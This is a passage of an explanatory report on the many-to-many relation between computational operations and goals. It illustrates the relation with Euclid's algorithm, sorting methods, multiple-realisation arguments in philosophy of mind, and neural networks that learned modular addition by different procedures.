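# The many-to-many relation between computational operations and goals

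## Operations, functions and goals

The relation between computational operations and goals is many-to-many, meaning that one operation can help people reach several goals and several operations can help them reach the same goal. A routine that sorts a list alphabetically helps a librarian find a title quickly and helps an accountant spot an invoice that somebody entered twice. Either could reach the same goal with a different sorting routine. The relation matters to psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers, who often infer a procedure from a task, or a goal from an observed procedure. They can go wrong if they assume that a task has only one possible procedure or that a procedure has only one possible goal.

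### Four descriptions of one event

Suppose somebody uses a computer to find the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, the largest whole number that divides both, which is 6. The physical process is the change of voltages in the chip. The procedure is the series of steps the chip works through. The input-output function is the whole collection of pairings the procedure gives, which matches (48, 18) with 6 and every other pair of positive whole numbers with an output. The person's goal is to write the fraction 18/48 in its lowest terms.

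An *operation* is a step or routine described by what it does to its inputs, not by its purpose. "Divide 48 by 18 and keep the remainder" is an operation, and "find the greatest common divisor" is a larger one. A *procedure* is a set of operations with an order and rules for choosing and repeating them. An *algorithm* is a procedure that can be stated independently of any programming language. Programmers can write one algorithm as many different programs, as Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic (2013) note in *Typologies of Computation viewed through the Prism of Computational Models*.

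An *input-output function* is the mathematical pairing of inputs with outputs, whatever procedure produces it. Rapaport (2013), in *What Is Computation?*, defines it as a set of pairs, no two of which have the same first element. The set performs no operations and does not show how the outputs were obtained. His example is the pairing of each number i with i + 1. One can compute i + 1 by adding 1 to i or, less directly, by doubling i, subtracting i, and adding 7 ÷ (3 + 4).

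When Rapaport lists the steps of the silly route, he puts "add 7" before the division. Followed literally, the steps yield (i + 7)/7, which is correct only when i is 0. The order looks like a slip, but it is an error only relative to a *specification*, a statement of what counts as a correct result, which here is "return i + 1".

A *goal* is a state of affairs that an agent, user or designer is trying to bring about. Software engineers treat goals and specifications as different documents. Letier and van Lamsweerde's *Deriving Operational Software Specifications from System Goals* derives the specifications of software services from goals, which it treats as statements of intent. A program can meet its specification without the user achieving their goal. If the person with the fraction types 45 instead of 48, the computer correctly returns 9, the greatest common divisor of 45 and 18. But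 9 does not divide 48, so the fraction stays as it was.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, separate goals from habits and reflexes by how flexibly they combine with new knowledge. Experimenters can test for this flexibility by moving the water in a maze that a rat has learned. If the rat soon stops going to the old spot, they take that as evidence of a goal. If it keeps going there, habit is the more likely explanation. On this view, the chip that finds a divisor need not have a goal, even though its user has one.

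It may still have a *purpose*, which is what a part, operation or system is for. Philosophers disagree about where purposes come from, and two candidates are a designer's intention and a history of selection. Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic allow the assumption that every computation has a goal for some agent, even if nobody knows what the goal is. This report's definition of an operation does not include that assumption.

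### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked on vision in the 1970s, proposed what is now the usual way of separating these descriptions. His top level covers what a system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The middle level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the algorithm that computes the outputs from the inputs. The bottom level is the hardware.

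Marr explained the scheme with a supermarket cash register, which computes addition. The register adds prices rather than multiplying them because of how shopping works: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not affect the bill, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and a refund cancels a purchase. At the middle level, the register might use decimal digits, adding the rightmost column first and carrying. A child with a pencil can follow the same algorithm, though the child and the register have nothing in common at the bottom level.

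Before Marr settled on three levels, he and Poggio described four in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, separating the mechanisms that carry out an algorithm from the hardware that realises those mechanisms. Poggio (2012) proposed an updated version in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* to reflect thirty years of change in computing and neuroscience. The levels are therefore one way of sorting explanations, and others are possible.

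Marr's top level combines what a system computes with why it computes it, but these can vary separately. A pupil who borrows the cash register to check her homework uses the same input-output function for a different goal. The goal also does not always determine the input-output function. Cubing two prices, adding the cubes and taking the cube root satisfies all four of the shopping rules that Marr thought singled out addition. It therefore helps to split his top level into the input-output function and the goal.

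### When an operation serves a goal

Operation o *serves* goal g in context c when carrying out o in c contributes to reaching g. The definition includes the context because the same operation can help in one situation and be useless in another. *A semantics for means-end relations* (Hughes, Kroes and Zwart, 2006) gives the example of starting a footrace. Pulling the trigger of the starter's pistol may start the race if the pistol is loaded with a blank, but cannot if it is empty.

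They make this exact with a logic that computer scientists designed for reasoning about programs. Write R(o, c) for the set of outcomes that o can have in situation c, and G for the set of situations in which the goal holds. Then:

- o is a sufficient means in c if R(o, c) is not empty and lies wholly inside G. Somebody can do o, and every outcome reaches the goal.
- o is a weakly sufficient means in c if R(o, c) overlaps G. Doing o might reach the goal.
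- o is a necessary means in c if somebody can reach the goal from c, and every way of reaching it includes o at some point.

In an earlier model, pulling the trigger of a loaded pistol is only weakly sufficient, because the pistol may misfire. *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* (Van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci, 2022) later analysed means and ends in a temporal logic that also represents the agent's expectations.

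Serving a goal is a looser relation than any of the three. Finding that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 contributes to reducing the fraction, but it is neither sufficient, since somebody still has to divide both numbers by 6, nor necessary, since one could cancel a 2 and then a 3. A workable test is whether o belongs to a course of action that can reach g from c, and whether the rest of that course would fail without o.

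Some such test is needed to exclude irrelevant operations. Hughes and colleagues imagine a person who flips a light switch thirty times just before dawn. The sun is up by the last flip, so the flipping meets the definition of a sufficient means to daylight, though it had nothing to do with it. They leave the fix open but suspect that the action should be compared with another that takes about as long. The leave-it-out test, which checks whether the result changes when an operation is removed, gives the right verdict if the same amount of time passes without the flips. It gives the wrong verdict when a second operation runs as a backup, because removing either one alone changes nothing. In that case, the test has to remove both.

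### One example in both directions

Euclid described his method for the greatest common divisor in the *Elements*, around 300 BC. In its modern form one divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the remainder, and repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is 0:

- 48 = 2 × 18 + 12
- 18 = 1 × 12 + 6
- 12 = 2 × 6 + 0

The answer is 6, the last remainder before 0. The method works because any number that divides both 48 and 18 also divides the remainder, 12, and any number that divides both 18 and 12 also divides 48. Each line therefore replaces the pair with a smaller pair that has the same common divisors.

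Schools often teach another method, in which students factorise both numbers into primes, 48 = 2⁴ × 3 and 18 = 2 × 3², and multiply the factors they share. These are one 2 and one 3, so the answer is again 6. The two procedures compute the same input-output function, and either serves the goal of reducing 18/48 to 3/8.

Euclid's algorithm can also serve a different goal, such as checking a key in RSA, an encryption system in which each user publishes a key for encrypting messages and keeps another for decrypting them. In a toy version, the user picks the primes 61 and 53, subtracts 1 from each and multiplies the results to get 60 × 52 = 3120. The encryption key includes an exponent, say 17, which must share no factor greater than 1 with 3120, because otherwise no matching decryption exponent exists. Euclid's algorithm gives the remainders 9, 8, 1 and 0, so the greatest common divisor is 1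 and 17 can be used. Factorising also works, since 3120 = 2⁴ × 3 × 5 × 13 and the prime 17 is not among these factors. But real keys involve numbers of several hundred digits, which can take far too long to factorise, so only Euclid's algorithm, which still finishes almost at once, serves the goal there.

The table sets these operations against their goals and adds an unrelated pair for contrast.

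| Operation | Reduce 18/48 | Check 17 against 3120 | Find a name quickly in a class register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid's steps | serves | serves | – |
| Factorising both numbers | serves | serves | – |
| Sorting the names | – | – | serves |

The column for 18/48 is many-to-one because it has two operations for one goal. The row for Euclid's steps is one-to-many because it has two goals for one operation. The block of four entries is many-to-many. Sorting and the class register are one-to-one only because the table is short. An index of names would serve the same goal and add a row.

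Psychologists who study motivation have names for the same patterns. Etkin (2023), in *Variety among Means*, writes that most goals have several means and calls these means the goal's equifinality set. A means that serves several goals at once is multifinal. Schumpe, Bélanger and colleagues (2018) give the example of a mouthwash that prevents cavities and whitens teeth. Their paper, *Counterfinality*, is mainly about means that serve one goal and damage another, as chocolate does for a dieter who enjoys food. The table leaves out this case and would need an entry for harm to include it.

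### Grain

The number of rows and columns in the table depends on *grain*, which is how finely one tells operations or goals apart when counting them. In another example from Hughes and colleagues, toggling a light switch 32 times is a different action from doing nothing, but it may have the same outcome, depending on how finely one distinguishes outcomes.

*When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) describes two extreme standards for counting programs as the same. The coarsest requires only that they compute the same input-output function, so it groups a fast method with a hopelessly slow search through every possibility. The finest requires identical code, so adding a comment produces a new program. Most people want a standard in between, but it is hard to say which. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in an earlier paper with the same title, compare Euclid's method by division with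 a version by repeated subtraction, which is closer to what Euclid wrote. Starting from 48 and 18, the subtractions give 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, and finally 6 and 6. They consider it debatable whether this is a second algorithm or the first with the divisions spelled out, and argue that no precise rule for sorting programs into algorithms can capture what people mean by "the same". Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* calls such decisions subjective.

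Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, gives a more definite answer for this case: the subtraction version is a more detailed way of doing the division version. Any program that carries out the subtraction version also carries out the division version, but the reverse does not hold, since a program can find remainders in some other way.

Changing the grain changes the pattern. Take the block of four entries, two operations by two goals. If one counts operations by their input-output function alone, Euclid's steps and factorising merge into a single row, "find the greatest common divisor", and the relation becomes one-to-many. If one goes the other way, and tells operations apart by their inputs and goals by the working that somebody wants to see on paper, it becomes one-to-one:

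| Operation | 3/8, with remainders shown | 3/8, with primes shown | 17 approved, with remainders shown | 17 approved, with primes shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid's steps on 48 and 18 | serves | – | – | – |
| Factorising 48 and 18 | – | serves | – | – |
| Euclid's steps on 3120 and 17 | – | – | serves | – |
| Factorising 3120 and 17 | – | – | – | serves |

Someone could reasonably have these finer goals. A teacher may well want to see the primes, and people often combine goals, as in Abel and Ho's example of running a marathon without getting injured. But a person who only wants 3/8 has neither of these finer goals and would be equally content with either result.

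Goals also raise their own counting problem. Researchers often write a goal as a reward function, a rule that scores an agent's states or actions with numbers. Doubling every score changes the numbers but not the order of preference. Abel and Ho would count the two versions as different notations for one goal, while someone who compared only the numbers would count two goals.

The many-to-many relation raises three questions. Is it a fact about operations and goals, or does it come only from the choice of rows and columns? If the same steps serve such different goals, can computation be defined by the steps alone, or must the definition also mention what they are for? How much can an observer conclude about the goal from a system's behaviour alone, or even from every step inside it? The same remainders, 9, 8, 1 and 0, show both that 17 is a usable exponent for the toy key and that the fraction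 17/3120 is in its lowest terms.

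## Several operations for one goal

Almost any goal seems to have several procedures if we distinguish procedures finely enough. This is more interesting if some of the differences don't depend on how we describe the procedures. Sorting is a good test case because anyone can follow the steps and count them.

### Two ways to sort eight papers

Suppose a teacher has eight exam papers in the order 6, 3, 8, 5, 7, 1, 4, 2 and wants to sort them from 1 to 8. In *insertion sort*, she builds a sorted stack one paper at a time, starting with the 6. She compares each new paper with those in the stack, from the highest number down, until she finds a lower number or reaches the end of the stack.

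| New paper | Papers she compares it with | Comparisons | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | 3 6 8 |
| 5 | 8, 6, 3 | 3 | 3 5 6 8 |
| 7 | 8, 6 | 2 | 3 5 6 7 8 |
| 1 | 8, 7, 6, 5, 3 | 5 | 1 3 5 6 7 8 |
| 4 | 8, 7, 6, 5, 3 | 5 | 1 3 4 5 6 7 8 |
| 2 | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 1 | 7 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 |

That makes 24 comparisons. In *merge sort* she sorts the papers in pairs, merges the pairs into fours, and merges the fours. To merge two sorted stacks, she compares their lowest papers, takes the lower one, and repeats until one stack is empty. Then she puts the rest of the other stack on the end.

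- The pairs become 3 6, 5 8, 1 7 and 2 4, after 4 comparisons.
- The fours become 3 5 6 8 and 1 2 4 7, after 3 comparisons each.
- The final merge takes 7 comparisons.

The total is 17. Both procedures compute the same input-output function and serve the teacher's goal, but they differ in which papers she compares and how often. Neither is always quicker. If the papers are already in order, insertion sort takes 7 comparisons and merge sort takes 12. For n papers, insertion sort can take as many as n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, while merge sort never takes more than n log₂ n − n + 1 when n is a power of 2. With 1,024 papers, the limits are 523,776 for insertion sort and 9,217 for merge sort. The sorted pile alone doesn't show which procedure the teacher used, but timing her on several piles probably would.

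### The argument from multiple realisation

Philosophers discuss the same idea under the name *multiple realisation*, in which different lower-level means bring about one higher-level property or task. Hilary Putnam introduced it into the philosophy of mind in 1967. He was arguing against the identity theory, which holds that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives his argument in two premises and a conclusion:

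1. Distinct kinds of physical state can realise at least some kinds of mental state.
2. If distinct physical kinds can realise a mental kind, that mental kind is not identical to any one of them.
3. So at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them or show that the conclusion matters less than it seems to. Putnam supported the first premise mainly with the example of pain. Mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel it, although their nervous systems differ greatly. Since the identity theory was meant to cover every mental kind, a single exception would refute it. Putnam also used hypothetical creatures, such as robots that feel pain. Unlike the octopus, these examples concern what could realise pain rather than what actually does.

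Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to all the sciences above physics, including psychology and economics. His version runs roughly as follows:

1. To reduce psychology to physics, scientists would need bridge laws, which equate each psychological kind with a physical kind.
2. Many different physical kinds realise each psychological kind, so the physical side of a bridge law would be a long list joined by "or".
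3. Such a list is very unlikely to be a kind that physics recognises, or to appear in any law of physics.
4. So psychology very probably does not reduce to physics, even if every psychological event is also a physical event.

An example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn shows what a reduction might miss. An American pedestrian sees a car crash, runs to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. Anybody who knows the emergency number, 911, and can guess what the pedestrian wants will predict another 1. A description of the pedestrian's nerves and muscles would cover one way of learning the number and one way of dialling it, but would leave out what this call has in common with emergency calls by people who learned or dialled the number differently.

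David Lewis accepted that pain could have different physical realisers but denied that this refuted the identity theory. He compared it to the claim that there is only one winning lottery number, which is true even though the number was 61 last week and is 03 this week, because the claim means one number per week. Likewise, pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. Jaegwon Kim made a similar case for reducing psychology separately for each kind of physical structure. Physicists do something like this with temperature, which is the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas and something else in a solid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* traces the case against reduction to the assumption that reduction needs an identity between mental and physical types. These arguments are compatible with one task having several procedures,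 since Lewis and Kim both allow for different physical realisers.

### Which differences count

In 1999, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale disputed the first premise. They argued that philosophers had made multiple realisation look common by using a coarse grain for mental states and a fine one for brain states. Calling what a human and an octopus feel "pain" ignores a great deal of difference between the two feelings, and someone who described their brains just as coarsely might find that those had a good deal in common too. Bechtel and Mundale also pointed out that neuroscientists use experiments on monkeys to work out what areas of the human brain do, which would be a strange method if each species did the same task in its own way.

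Sungsu Kim replied that monkeys and humans may have similar brains because they inherited them from a common ancestor, so the similarity is not evidence about whether other brains could do the same job. A better test would compare species that evolved an ability separately. Ronald Endicott had earlier offered evidence from individual brains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, different neural structures in the same brain can take over a task after injury or during development. Critics dispute this evidence too, because the different structures may still work in the same way.

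Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro turned this kind of doubt into a criterion in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). In their view, two things are a genuine case of multiple realisation only if they meet four conditions:

- One way of classifying things puts them in the same kind.
- Another way puts them in different kinds.
- The features that separate them in the second classification are among the features that give them their shared place in the first.
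- The difference goes beyond the individual variation that the first classification already allows within the kind.

A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design fail the third condition, because both metals are rigid enough to pull a cork and their differences don't help. A spring mousetrap and a glue trap pass, because the spring and the glue catch the mouse. Two spring traps, one with a slightly stiffer spring, differ in a way that matters to catching mice, but they fail the fourth condition because mousetraps vary in strength anyway.

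Insertion sort and merge sort look like a genuine case by this standard. They differ in which papers the teacher compares and when, and she puts the papers in order by making those comparisons. Running the same sorting program on two makes of chip is more like changing the metal of the corkscrew. A harder case is a teacher who uses insertion sort but starts from the lowest paper in the stack each time. On the eight papers above, she makes 15 comparisons instead of 24, fewer than merge sort needs. The difference is clearly relevant to the task, yet most programmers would call her method a variant of insertion sort, and it is unclear whether the fourth condition excludes it.

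Kenneth Aizawa defends a looser standard, under which one difference can compensate for another. If one wire is twice as long as another of the same metal but also has twice the cross-sectional area, the two have the same resistance. A scientific law explains why, and Aizawa counts such cases as multiple realisation. If he is right, multiple realisation is common, though many of the cases are less striking than Putnam's. The choice of standard matters most for brains, where there is no agreed list of the steps. The steps in sorting are known, and insertion sort and merge sort count as different under either standard.

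### When two programs are the same algorithm

Counting the procedures is much harder, because it requires a rule for when two programs express the same algorithm. The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise one, and Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich responded by arguing against any such rule.

The rule would have to be an equivalence relation to sort programs into groups that don't overlap. This means that every program must be the same as itself. If A is the same as B, then B must be the same as A. And if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C. Blass and colleagues find the most trouble with this last property, called transitivity.

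One of their examples is the way Blass sorts exam papers. He divides the pile into small stacks of between three and six, sorts each stack by insertion, and then merges the stacks in pairs. The size of the stacks is only a matter of convenience. With stacks of one paper the method is merge sort, and with a single stack that holds the whole pile it is insertion sort. For the eight papers above, the counts come out as follows:

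| Papers in each starting stack | Total comparisons |
|---|---|
| 1 (merge sort) | 17 |
| 2 | 17 |
| 4 | 18 |
| 8 (insertion sort) | 24 |

The top two rows involve exactly the same comparisons. With a larger pile, Blass could change the stack sizes one paper at a time, and each change would look too small to produce a new algorithm. But if each algorithm in this chain is the same as the next, then by transitivity insertion sort is the same as merge sort.

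This is a version of the old puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. People do not conclude from the puzzle that a heap is the same as a single grain, and they need not conclude from this example that the two sorting procedures are the same. The example suggests that no precise rule will match everyone's intuitions in every case, but it is a weaker objection to a rule adopted for a particular job, such as one that draws the line at stacks of four.

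Blass and colleagues think that purpose is an important source of disagreement about whether two programs are the same. A programmer short of memory may count two programs as different when somebody with a large computer would not. A mathematician who wants to extend a method to new objects cares mostly about the idea behind it. They mention a variant that people still call Euclid's algorithm, although it uses the distance to the nearest multiple instead of the ordinary remainder. For 48 and 18, the multiple of 18 nearest to 48 is 54, so the first step gives 6 instead of the usual 12.

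Bergstra and Middelburg (2014), in *On Algorithmic Equivalence of Instruction Sequences for Computing Bit String Functions*, respond to the difficulty by allowing degrees. Programs may express the same algorithm to a greater or lesser extent, and several equivalence relations may each capture part of the idea. They defined one for short programs that work on strings of 0s and 1s. Ten years later, Middelburg (2024), in *On the Formalization of the Notion of an Algorithm*, dropped the restriction to such strings. He represents a procedure as a flowchart whose boxes either perform an operation or check a condition, together with a statement of what each box does. Three relations between such flowcharts follow, from the strictest to the loosest:

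- *Isomorphism* holds when one can turn one flowchart into the other by relabelling its parts.
- *Algorithmic equivalence* holds when each procedure can match the other step for step.
- *Computational equivalence* is the same, except that one ignores the steps that only check a condition.

Two examples show that isomorphism, algorithmic equivalence and computational equivalence differ. If two branches of a flowchart each end with a copy of the same operation, merging the copies into one box changes the chart's shape, so the new chart is not isomorphic to the original, but the steps carried out stay the same. In the second example, a loop repeats an operation until a test succeeds, and a copy of the loop with an easier test is added before it. The sequence of operations stays the same, but the new procedure makes an extra check when it moves from the first loop to the second, so the two procedures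 are computationally equivalent but not algorithmically equivalent.

Middelburg thinks that isomorphism is too strict and computational equivalence too loose, and that algorithmic equivalence is likely to be an appropriate choice. Algorithmically equivalent procedures take the same number of steps on matching inputs. If each input matches itself, Euclid's division and subtraction methods are different algorithms, since they take different numbers of steps on 48 and 18. Someone who thinks of both as Euclid's algorithm will not accept that, so the proposal does not refute Blass and colleagues. It does give a definite count of algorithms to people willing to distinguish them this finely. A companion paper, Middelburg's *Formalizing the Notions of Non-Interactive and Interactive Algorithms* (2024), extends the approach to algorithms that leave some choices open or exchange information with their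 surroundings while they run.

Seiller wants a definition that is also independent of how a machine represents its data, so that it could cover analogue, quantum and biological computing. The coarsest standard requires only that two programs compute the same input-output function, but *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* notes that no general method can decide this for every pair of programs.

### Networks that learned to add on a clock

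People designed both sorting procedures, but nobody writes the procedure that a neural network uses. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers until the outputs are right. Researchers can therefore check whether different procedures arise without anyone choosing them. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examines this question using modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. The networks in the paper learned to add on a clock with 59 numbers, from 0 to 58.

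Many of the trained networks represented the numbers as points spaced around a circle. Earlier researchers had found networks that added the angles of the two points, a procedure Zhong and colleagues call the *Clock*. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. To add the angles using coordinates, the network has to multiply the coordinates of one point by those of the other.

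In the other procedure, the *Pizza*, the network finds the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies close to the centre in the direction of 15°. For 8 and 5, which also add up to 1, it lies farther out at 195°, exactly opposite. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on this one line through the centre, and every other total has its own line. The network gets the answer by identifying the line the midpoint is on, like finding the right pair of opposite slices in a pizza. It can do this with averages and absolute values, without multiplying the inputs.

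The Pizza fails when two numbers are directly opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the totals are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. The networks made up for this by using several circles at once, with the numbers in a different order around each.

For one circle, the two procedures predict different scores for a candidate answer c when the inputs are a and b:

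- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between consecutive numbers. Both scores are highest when c is the right answer, except when the Pizza's extra factor makes all of its scores zero. That factor shrinks as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle.

Zhong and colleagues used these formulas to tell the procedures apart. They compared a standard network with one that lacked working *attention*, a component that weights inputs by numbers computed from the inputs themselves, which lets the network multiply them. In the network without attention, the score for the right answer depended heavily on how far apart the inputs were. A measure of this dependence, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when distance matters more, was 0.17 for that network and 0.85 for the standard one. They also measured how similarly a score responded to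 small changes in either input. The responses were 99.37% alike in the network without attention, as they should be if it averages the inputs, and 33.36% alike in the standard one.

With all their circles in place, both networks answered every sum correctly. When all but one circle were removed, the network without attention got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for inputs at certain distances from each other. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while the standard network got all of them right. For single circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores of the network without attention, and the Clock formula about 75%. Together these tests are persuasive because they include changes to the network's internals as well as measurements of its outputs.

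The researchers also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention. As they increased it, the networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. Some networks seemed to use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

Clock and Pizza may not be the usual outcomes, although *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) also found Pizza. Only 34.31% of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly had circular representations by the study's definition, and the share was about 12% or less in deeper networks. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of their procedures to later work. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), however, describes circles as a robust finding across many studies of modular addition. Part of the gap may come from definitions,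 since Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular only if it scored at least 99.5% on their measure.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the Clock and the Pizza both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, a number from 0 to 11 that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. If it also leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, it must be 3, 7 or 11, so it is 7. Similarly, each group of neurons in the networks favours evenly spaced numbers, such as roughly every fourth one, and the right answer is the number with the most support from all the groups together. The spacing is approximate because 59 is prime, so it can't be divided evenly by 4 or any other such interval.

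*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly finds that networks tend to produce output scores with the same overall shape, though it analyzes only modular addition. At this coarser level of description, the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one procedure. They still differ in whether they multiply or average, and in which sums they get wrong when a researcher removes circles. Those differences concern how the networks find the answer, so by Polger and Shapiro's standard the case for counting them as two procedures remains fairly good.

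### Duplicates and degenerate parts

Having several ways to do something is different from having several copies of one way. Biologists use the word *degeneracy* for structurally different parts that can do the same job in some conditions but different jobs in others. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in 2001 that degeneracy is common throughout living things.

Some cancer drugs, for example, block the EGF receptor, a protein on the surface of cells that passes on signals to grow. A tumour may keep growing because other receptors, which the drug does not block, pass on some of the same signals. If the tumour had only extra copies of the EGF receptor, a sufficient dose would block those too. Installing a second identical pump has the same weakness, since a fault in the design affects both pumps.

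The teacher's sorting methods overlap in a similar way. Either will put a shuffled pile in order, but she can also use the insertion step to file a late paper and the merging step to combine two classes' piles. An observer who only saw her sort shuffled piles might think one of the methods was redundant. Biologists face the same problem when they disable a gene and see no change. They may have removed a duplicate, or a gene with another function that the experiment didn't test.

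## Several goals for one operation

One operation can serve several goals if somebody reuses it. For example, a teacher filing a late paper uses the same insertion step that she uses to sort a whole pile. A single run of an operation can also serve two goals at once, or serve one goal and have a useful side effect.

### Reuse, double duty and side effects

Suppose the teacher sorts a pile of numbered exam papers on Monday to copy the marks into her register in order. On Friday she sorts another pile to check for missing papers, because gaps in the numbers are easy to spot in a sorted pile. This is reuse, because sorting serves a different goal in each context.

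If she sorts one pile for both reasons, a single run serves two goals. If she sorts it only to copy the marks but happens to notice that paper 5 is missing, noticing the gap is a useful side effect, not a goal, because she wasn't trying to check the pile.

The teacher could make the same comparisons and end up with the same sorted pile whether or not she wanted to check for gaps. One way to find out is to change the situation, much as experimenters move the water in a rat's maze. Suppose the papers have random codes instead of consecutive numbers, so that sorting no longer reveals a gap. If she wants to know whether any are missing, she will find another way to check, such as counting them, but she won't bother if she only wants to copy the marks. A side effect can also become a goal. After finding one paper missing, she may start sorting partly to look for others, without changing how she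 sorts.

### Two goals or one composite goal

Sorting for two reasons might also count as sorting for one composite goal, "marks copied and missing papers found", in which case the one-to-many pattern would disappear. Counting goals this way is reasonable in some cases, since people do have composite goals, such as running a marathon without getting injured.

One way to tell two goals from one composite goal is to take away one part and see whether the other still gives a reason to act. If a colleague confirms that no papers are missing, the teacher still has a reason to sort them, which suggests that she had two goals. If a runner learns that the marathon would certainly injure her and no longer sees any point in finishing it, her goal was composite.

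An operation can also be a means to each of two goals without being a means to the composite goal of achieving both. If every possible outcome of an operation satisfies the first goal and every outcome satisfies the second, then every outcome satisfies both, so a sufficient means to each goal is a sufficient means to the composite. But a weakly sufficient means only might succeed, and the outcomes that satisfy one goal may not satisfy the other. Suppose an office books an hour on a shared computer, and the payroll and the backup each take the full hour. The booking might lead to a finished payroll or a finished backup, but not both.

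Abel and Ho illustrate a related problem with a rat and three pieces of cheese. In one situation, the rat's goal is to reach a big cheese and a small blue one. In another, it is to reach the big cheese and a small pink one. The best route in each case bends towards the small cheese. A rat that averaged the two routes might walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. To reach all three, it has to plan for the composite goal from the start.

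Sorting has the same problem. Suppose an accountant wants her invoices grouped by supplier, with each supplier's invoices in date order. If she sorts by supplier and then by date, the second sort breaks up the supplier groups. Sorting by date and then by supplier works if the second sort keeps each supplier's invoices in their existing order.

Adding a goal can undermine the original one. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, also tries to beat her time from the day before. If she scores a point for every minute of improvement, she can collect points forever by alternating between times of 50 and 45 minutes. She gains five points every other day without getting faster. If she also loses a point for every minute she slows down, the cycle gains her no points overall. As Abel and Ho recount, Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in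 1999 that extra rewards may change which behaviour is best unless they take a form of this kind, a difference between the value of the new state and the value of the old one.

Reuse of an operation by people with unrelated goals is better evidence that it can serve several goals than reuse by one person. One teacher's two goals could arguably be a single composite goal. A composite goal is much harder to find for a librarian and an accountant who have never met, because neither wants what the other wants.

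### The chess program and the war

Jerry Fodor described an extreme case of reuse in 1978, following a suggestion by Georges Rey. In Rapaport's (2015) retelling in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, one computer runs a chess program, another simulates the Six-Day War of 1967, and both go through identical internal steps. A chess player could read a number as the position of a bishop, while a historian could read the same number as the position of a tank brigade.

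Dennett (1991) writes in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* that Fodor's target was AI in general and procedural semantics in particular. Procedural semantics holds, roughly, that an expression's meaning lies in the procedures a computer carries out in response to it. If the same steps could be about either chess or a war, the steps alone do not determine what the symbols mean or what the goal is. The goals differ because the chess player wants to win and the historian wants to know how the fighting might have gone.

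Real chess programs and war simulations would probably not match, because the rules of chess have little to do with how armies move. But two simpler games do match. In noughts and crosses, players take turns claiming squares and try to get three in a row. In the other game, they take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9 and try to hold three that add up to 15. The numbers can be arranged in a grid with 2, 7, 6 in the top row, 9, 5, 1 in the middle and 4, 3, 8 at the bottom. Every row, column and diagonal then adds up to 15, and no other three different numbers from 1 to 9 do.

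A program that plays one game can therefore play the other using the same steps. It stores which numbers each player holds and checks them against the eight winning trios. If the opponent holds 5 and 4, the program takes 6, which blocks a diagonal on the grid and stops the opponent from reaching 15 in the number game.

Rapaport collects several similar cases. A program that plays the murder-mystery game Clue using only one general rule of logical inference could also prove theorems unrelated to the game. The mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn once overheard some chemists puzzling over a molecular structure and thought they were discussing lattice theory, a branch of mathematics. He gave them an answer about lattices, which they understood as an answer about chemistry.

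Rapaport also cites a biographical note about the physicist Veit Elser, which mentions a method for analysing X-ray diffraction data that can solve Sudoku puzzles "with a few modifications". In X-ray diffraction, researchers fire X-rays at a crystal, record the pattern of scattered rays, and look for an arrangement of atoms that would produce it. A Sudoku player looks for an arrangement of digits that fits the rules and the digits already in the grid. Both tasks involve satisfying several constraints at once, so the same search method could plausibly do both if given different constraints. This is a weaker example than the number game because the modifications make the X-ray method and the Sudoku solver different procedures when described in detail, though they have a large part in common.

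### From Euclid to drum patterns

Euclid's procedure shows more clearly how much carries over, because one can follow it by hand. Suppose a drummer wants to play 3 beats in a bar of 8 equal pulses, as evenly as possible. The gaps can't all be equal, because 3 does not divide 8. She starts with 3 beats and 5 silent pulses, adds one silent pulse to each beat, and then adds the remaining 2 to two of the three groups. With x for a beat and o for a silent pulse, this gives xoo xoo xo.

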